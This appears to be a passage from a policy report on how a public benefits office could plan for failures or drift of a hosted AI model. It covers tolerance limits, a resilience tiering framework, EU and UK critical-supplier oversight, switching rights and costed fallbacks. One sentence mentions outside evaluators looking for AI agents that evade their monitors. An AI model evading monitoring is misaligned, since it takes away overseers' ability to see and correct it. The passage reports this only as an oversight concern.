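To work out how many practised caseworkers it needs, the benefits office first has to know how long claimants can wait for their money. British banks and insurers already have to set such limits. Their regulators call the aim *operational resilience*, the ability to keep an important service going, or restore it soon enough, when something it relies on fails.

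### Setting a limit on interruptions

Under the British rules, as Shelby describes them, a financial firm names its important services and sets a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable. It then lists what each service relies on, including suppliers, and shows that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible emergency.

The benefits office could do the same exercise, even though it isn't a financial firm. It has to keep paying claimants, and the model is only one of the things it relies on to do that. Suppose the office decides that no claim may wait more than five working days. It receives 500 claims a day, and without the model its caseworkers can review 250 a day alongside their other work. After five days of this, 1,250 claims would be waiting. Those would take another five days to review, so the next claimant would wait longer than the limit. The office could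 therefore cope with outages of a few hours, like those of 3 September 2026, but not with a suspension of almost three weeks, like that of Fable 5, unless it paid some claims unread.

A limit in days does not help when a model keeps running but its output is poor. Shelby recommends that organisations also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed. The office might set this limit at 45 percent honest claims among the flags it investigates in a month. That share rose from 36 to 47 percent after the new filing rules, so the office would probably discover the fault after one month instead of six. In the five months between, the model would have flagged 1,350 more honest people than at the old rate. The office would still need random audits to discover a fall in detection from 80 to 60 percent, because honest claims would then make up only 43 percent of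 flags, which is within the limit.

Shelby admits that such monitoring is much harder for a hosted model, whose version may change without notice. British authorities are working on a *shared-responsibility model* that would settle which checks the provider and the deployer must each do.

### Classifying the office's AI systems

Shelby's *AI Resilience Framework* sorts an organisation's AI systems by how much an important service would suffer without them (*criticality*) and how easily the organisation could manage without them (*substitutability*). A system is *substitutable* if another model could take over with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the service could fall back on something worse, such as manual work, and *irreducible* if neither is possible. Together, the two measures give four tiers, which the table applies to the benefits office.

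| Tier | Criticality and substitutability | Example in the benefits office | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | Flagging claims, if nobody can still do it by hand | Tell senior management, plan an exit and work on a replacement |
| 2 | High, substitutable or degradable | Flagging claims, while enough caseworkers stay in practice | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
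| 3 | Low, irreducible | Searching old scanned files | Check that nothing important comes to rely on it |
| 4 | Low, substitutable | Translating leaflets | Ordinary monitoring |

The flagging model appears in two tiers because its tier depends on whether staff can still do the work without it. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose chatbot answers customers, with a staffed contact centre that can take over. If the firm cuts the contact centre to save money, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when it is still in the plan but the people or skills it relies on have gone. The benefits office could check whether its own fallback works by switching the model off for a day and counting how many claims its caseworkers process.

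The office should also list all the systems each provider supplies. If one company supplies the flagging, translation and file search, losing it would disrupt all three. Separate forms for each system would not show this.

No organisation has yet shown that the framework works. Shelby illustrates it with invented firms, and two managers could disagree about whether manual review at half speed counts as a fallback. In the benefits office, manual review is an adequate fallback for a one-week interruption but not a three-week one, so a tier means little without a stated length of interruption.

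### Critical suppliers to banks

A bank can list its own suppliers, but it can't see how many other banks depend on them. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial regulators some power over the suppliers themselves.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. The three European financial authorities used these registers to find critical suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they considered how important a supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. In Britain, the Treasury designates critical third parties under a 2023 law.

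| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, BlackRock |
| Specialist AI companies among them | None | None |
| Overseers | One of three European authorities leads for each supplier | Bank of England and two other regulators jointly |

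ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European companies. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the British total rose from four to nine on 17 November. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their cloud services. But British oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, so designating Google Cloud doesn't mean that anyone is checking the models it hosts.

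Specialist AI companies will probably join the European list. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, expects them to meet the criteria but gave no timetable. In Britain, a parliamentary committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

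The history of cloud computing suggests that bringing AI companies under oversight could take years. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). The first cloud companies came under oversight five years later. The committee raised the concentration of AI models as a possible systemic risk in April 2025. The same delay would bring AI companies under oversight in 2030, though it should take less time now that the law exists.

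In the UK, designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. Regulators can also make and enforce rules for them. In the EU, suppliers face audits and possibly on-site inspections, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. In both systems, each bank remains responsible for its own contingency plans.

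The European regulators' power to change how a supplier works is weaker. They can penalise a supplier that obstructs an inspection, but can only recommend improvements. If the supplier refuses to make them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. That threat is least credible against a supplier that is hard to replace, and difficulty of replacement is one reason for designating a supplier. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited. Oversight was to start in 2026 with only about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, or fewer than two for each designated company.

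Oversight is too new for anyone to know how many failures it prevents. Suppliers and other third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Both companies had been on the European list for about a year. Banks still need to cope with such outages themselves. The European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of how banks would maintain critical functions if a cloud supplier failed (Libnanews, *Banks*).

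Financial regulators require banks to list what their services rely on, but their rules don't cover a benefits office. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary technology committee, says Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supply as much as 80 percent of the cloud services the British government buys. She told Bloomberg that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). A government in that position has not yet made the list that a bank must make.

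### What portability rules cover

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to leave their provider. The provider may require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It may charge no more than its own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing. However, a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early doesn't count as a switching charge, so a benefits office that leaves a three-year contract early might still have to pay a penalty.

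The Act's broad definition of a cloud service probably covers many hosted AI models, though this may depend on how the provider supplies them. The strongest duty, to help a departing customer get comparable results from the new provider, applies only to basic infrastructure such as rented servers. Providers of other services mainly have to offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a common format. They can withhold their own trade secrets and intellectual property.

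US federal agencies have guidance instead of a general right to switch. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told them to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, for example with contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer, and clear pricing. Such terms can cover more than the Data Act does, but only if an agency negotiates them before it signs.

Suppose the benefits office uses such rights to move to another provider. Its claims records and prompts arrive intact, but the office has to test every prompt again on the new model. If the old provider had tuned its model on the office's past decisions, the office can take those decisions but perhaps not the tuned model. The caseworkers also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. If notice and transfer take three months, the faulty model will flag 810 more honest people in that time than would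 have been flagged at the old rate, even if testing causes no further delay.

Rules that make switching easier can also raise prices. Xu and colleagues use a formal model to analyse a law that would force a provider to publish everything that helps customers adapt its AI model. In their analysis, some of this information also makes a rival's AI model easier to adopt. A provider that had kept its fee low to build loyalty would expect to lose the customer anyway, so it would raise the fee while it could. The customer would then spend less on adapting the AI model to its work, and the resulting loss can exceed the later gain from easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*. The trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to a new model, so an office would benefit from keeping test cases that work with any provider. The Data Act requires much less disclosure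 than the law in the analysis, and nobody has observed the trap in practice.

### Outside checks on AI providers

An office that can't easily switch AI providers has more need for someone else to check its provider. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a dangerous model might protect the public, but every deployer would lose access to it, as happened to users of Fable 5. Deployers therefore have another reason to prepare a fallback.

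Laws on incident reporting mostly cover severe and obvious harm. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition covers dangers such as a theft of the model that leads to deaths, so a benefits model that flags too many honest people wouldn't qualify. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems is broader and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a provider that sees only a gradual rise in wrong flags may not recognise it as a reportable incident. The benefits office would gain more if providers simply had to tell all their customers when one customer confirms a fault.

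Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. An audit's usefulness depends on who chooses the auditors and what they may inspect. Even a good audit examines a provider at only one point in time, and a hosted model may change the following week.

Evaluators who work inside the company could follow such changes as they happen. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research's trial review of OpenAI found several weaknesses in its internal systems, which suggests that such access can be useful. But the promise is voluntary, so a company could restrict access when it becomes inconvenient. Evaluators looking for agents that evade their monitors will also probably miss a problem with payslips.

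| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Use to a benefits office with faulty flags |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of critical suppliers to finance | In force | Indirect at most |
| Data Act switching rights | In force, with free switching due on 12 January 2027 | Helps it move its data |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | In force | Only if the fault lies in the underlying model and the Commission takes it up |
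| AI Act incident reports for high-risk uses such as benefits | Due on 2 December 2027 | Only if someone classes the fault as serious |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Unlikely to find this kind of fault |

### Comparing fallbacks

The office has to keep paying claimants while it waits for regulators to act. Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI supply chains generally lack the redundancy that would let a customer isolate a faulty part and keep working. The office therefore has to arrange that redundancy itself.

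| Fallback | Main cost | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Keeping two models tested and connected | Errors that both models make, or a failure of a cloud service they share |
| Model on the office's own computers | Equipment, and staff who can run and update it | The model's own errors, or a failure of the office's equipment |
| Simple written rule | More wrong flags and more missed claims | Changes that the rule's authors didn't foresee |
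| Manual work | Keeping enough practised caseworkers | Interruptions that outlast their capacity |

The payments company Form3, one of the companies Britain designated in November, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Using more than one provider is easier for payments than for AI, because the same software should process a payment the same way on any cloud. Two AI models may disagree about the same claim, so whether the office stops a claimant's money could depend on which provider was working that day. The office would have to test both models on the same old claims and decide how much disagreement it could accept.

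The office would also have to find out where each model runs. Marciniak warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that models from different companies may depend on the same cloud provider. Running a model on the office's own computers avoids this problem, but a small local model may be less accurate than one hosted in the cloud.

A simple rule takes little work to run. Suppose the office flags any claim whose stated income differs from tax records by more than a fixed amount, and that this catches half of improper claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. It would flag 1,400 claims a month, 900 of them honest. Caseworkers could review these in 233 hours, slightly less time than they now spend on the model's flags. Shelby similarly suggests that a bank which replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with a learned model might keep a maintained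 set of rules in reserve. A simple rule can also be badly wrong, as Robodebt showed, so the office would have to test this one as carefully as the model.

Reviewing all 10,000 claims manually would cost about $40,000 a month in wages, compared with about $6,100 for the 1,520 flagged ones. Keeping enough extra caseworkers to switch to full manual review at any time would cost about $407,000 a year, not much less than the $500,000 for a single move to another provider. When they aren't needed for full review, the extra caseworkers could hear appeals and audit unflagged claims, which would also keep them in practice.

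Combining fallbacks would be much cheaper. With no extra staff, the office can review 250 of each day's 500 claims. The simple rule would select 70 of these, and caseworkers could choose the other 180 at random. If they caught every improper claim they reviewed, about 15 a day would still get through, compared with 10 when the model works normally. The office could pay the remaining claims without delay and keep this up for weeks. The estimate is optimistic because a ten-minute review will miss some improper claims. Caseworkers who weren't used to this pace would also have to put off other duties.

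A simple rule may be the best fallback during an outage but a poor replacement for a model that is drifting. After the new filing rules, the model flags 720 honest people a month, but the simple rule would flag 900 and catch fewer improper claims. The office would do better to keep the model's flags and stop payments only after a caseworker has read the file. Those reviews would take the 253 hours the office had originally planned for them. They wouldn't catch the improper claims the model misses, and they only help if caseworkers actually read the files.

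### Whether compliance costs favour large providers

Rules meant to protect deployers from dependence could drive out the smaller providers they might have switched to, because audits, reports and security tests cost money however few customers a provider has. If these duties cost $1 million a year, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 5 percent of it on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, would spend less than 0.01 percent.

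Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites then used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated. The websites had to comply with the law as well as the suppliers, and many presumably felt safer with a large company. A bank that has to justify its suppliers under DORA might reason the same way. Andries says AI companies are interested in joining the regime, perhaps partly because that would reassure banks.

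Lawmakers have tried to limit this effect by putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risks, and the Act presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power do. Some of California's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The British Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers. These limits spare small providers the legal duties, but customers can still ask every bidder for the same certificates. A benefits office could instead ask bidders to run their models on a few hundred of its old claims. This would cost a small provider little, and the office would learn more about how well the model handles its claims than it would from a certificate.
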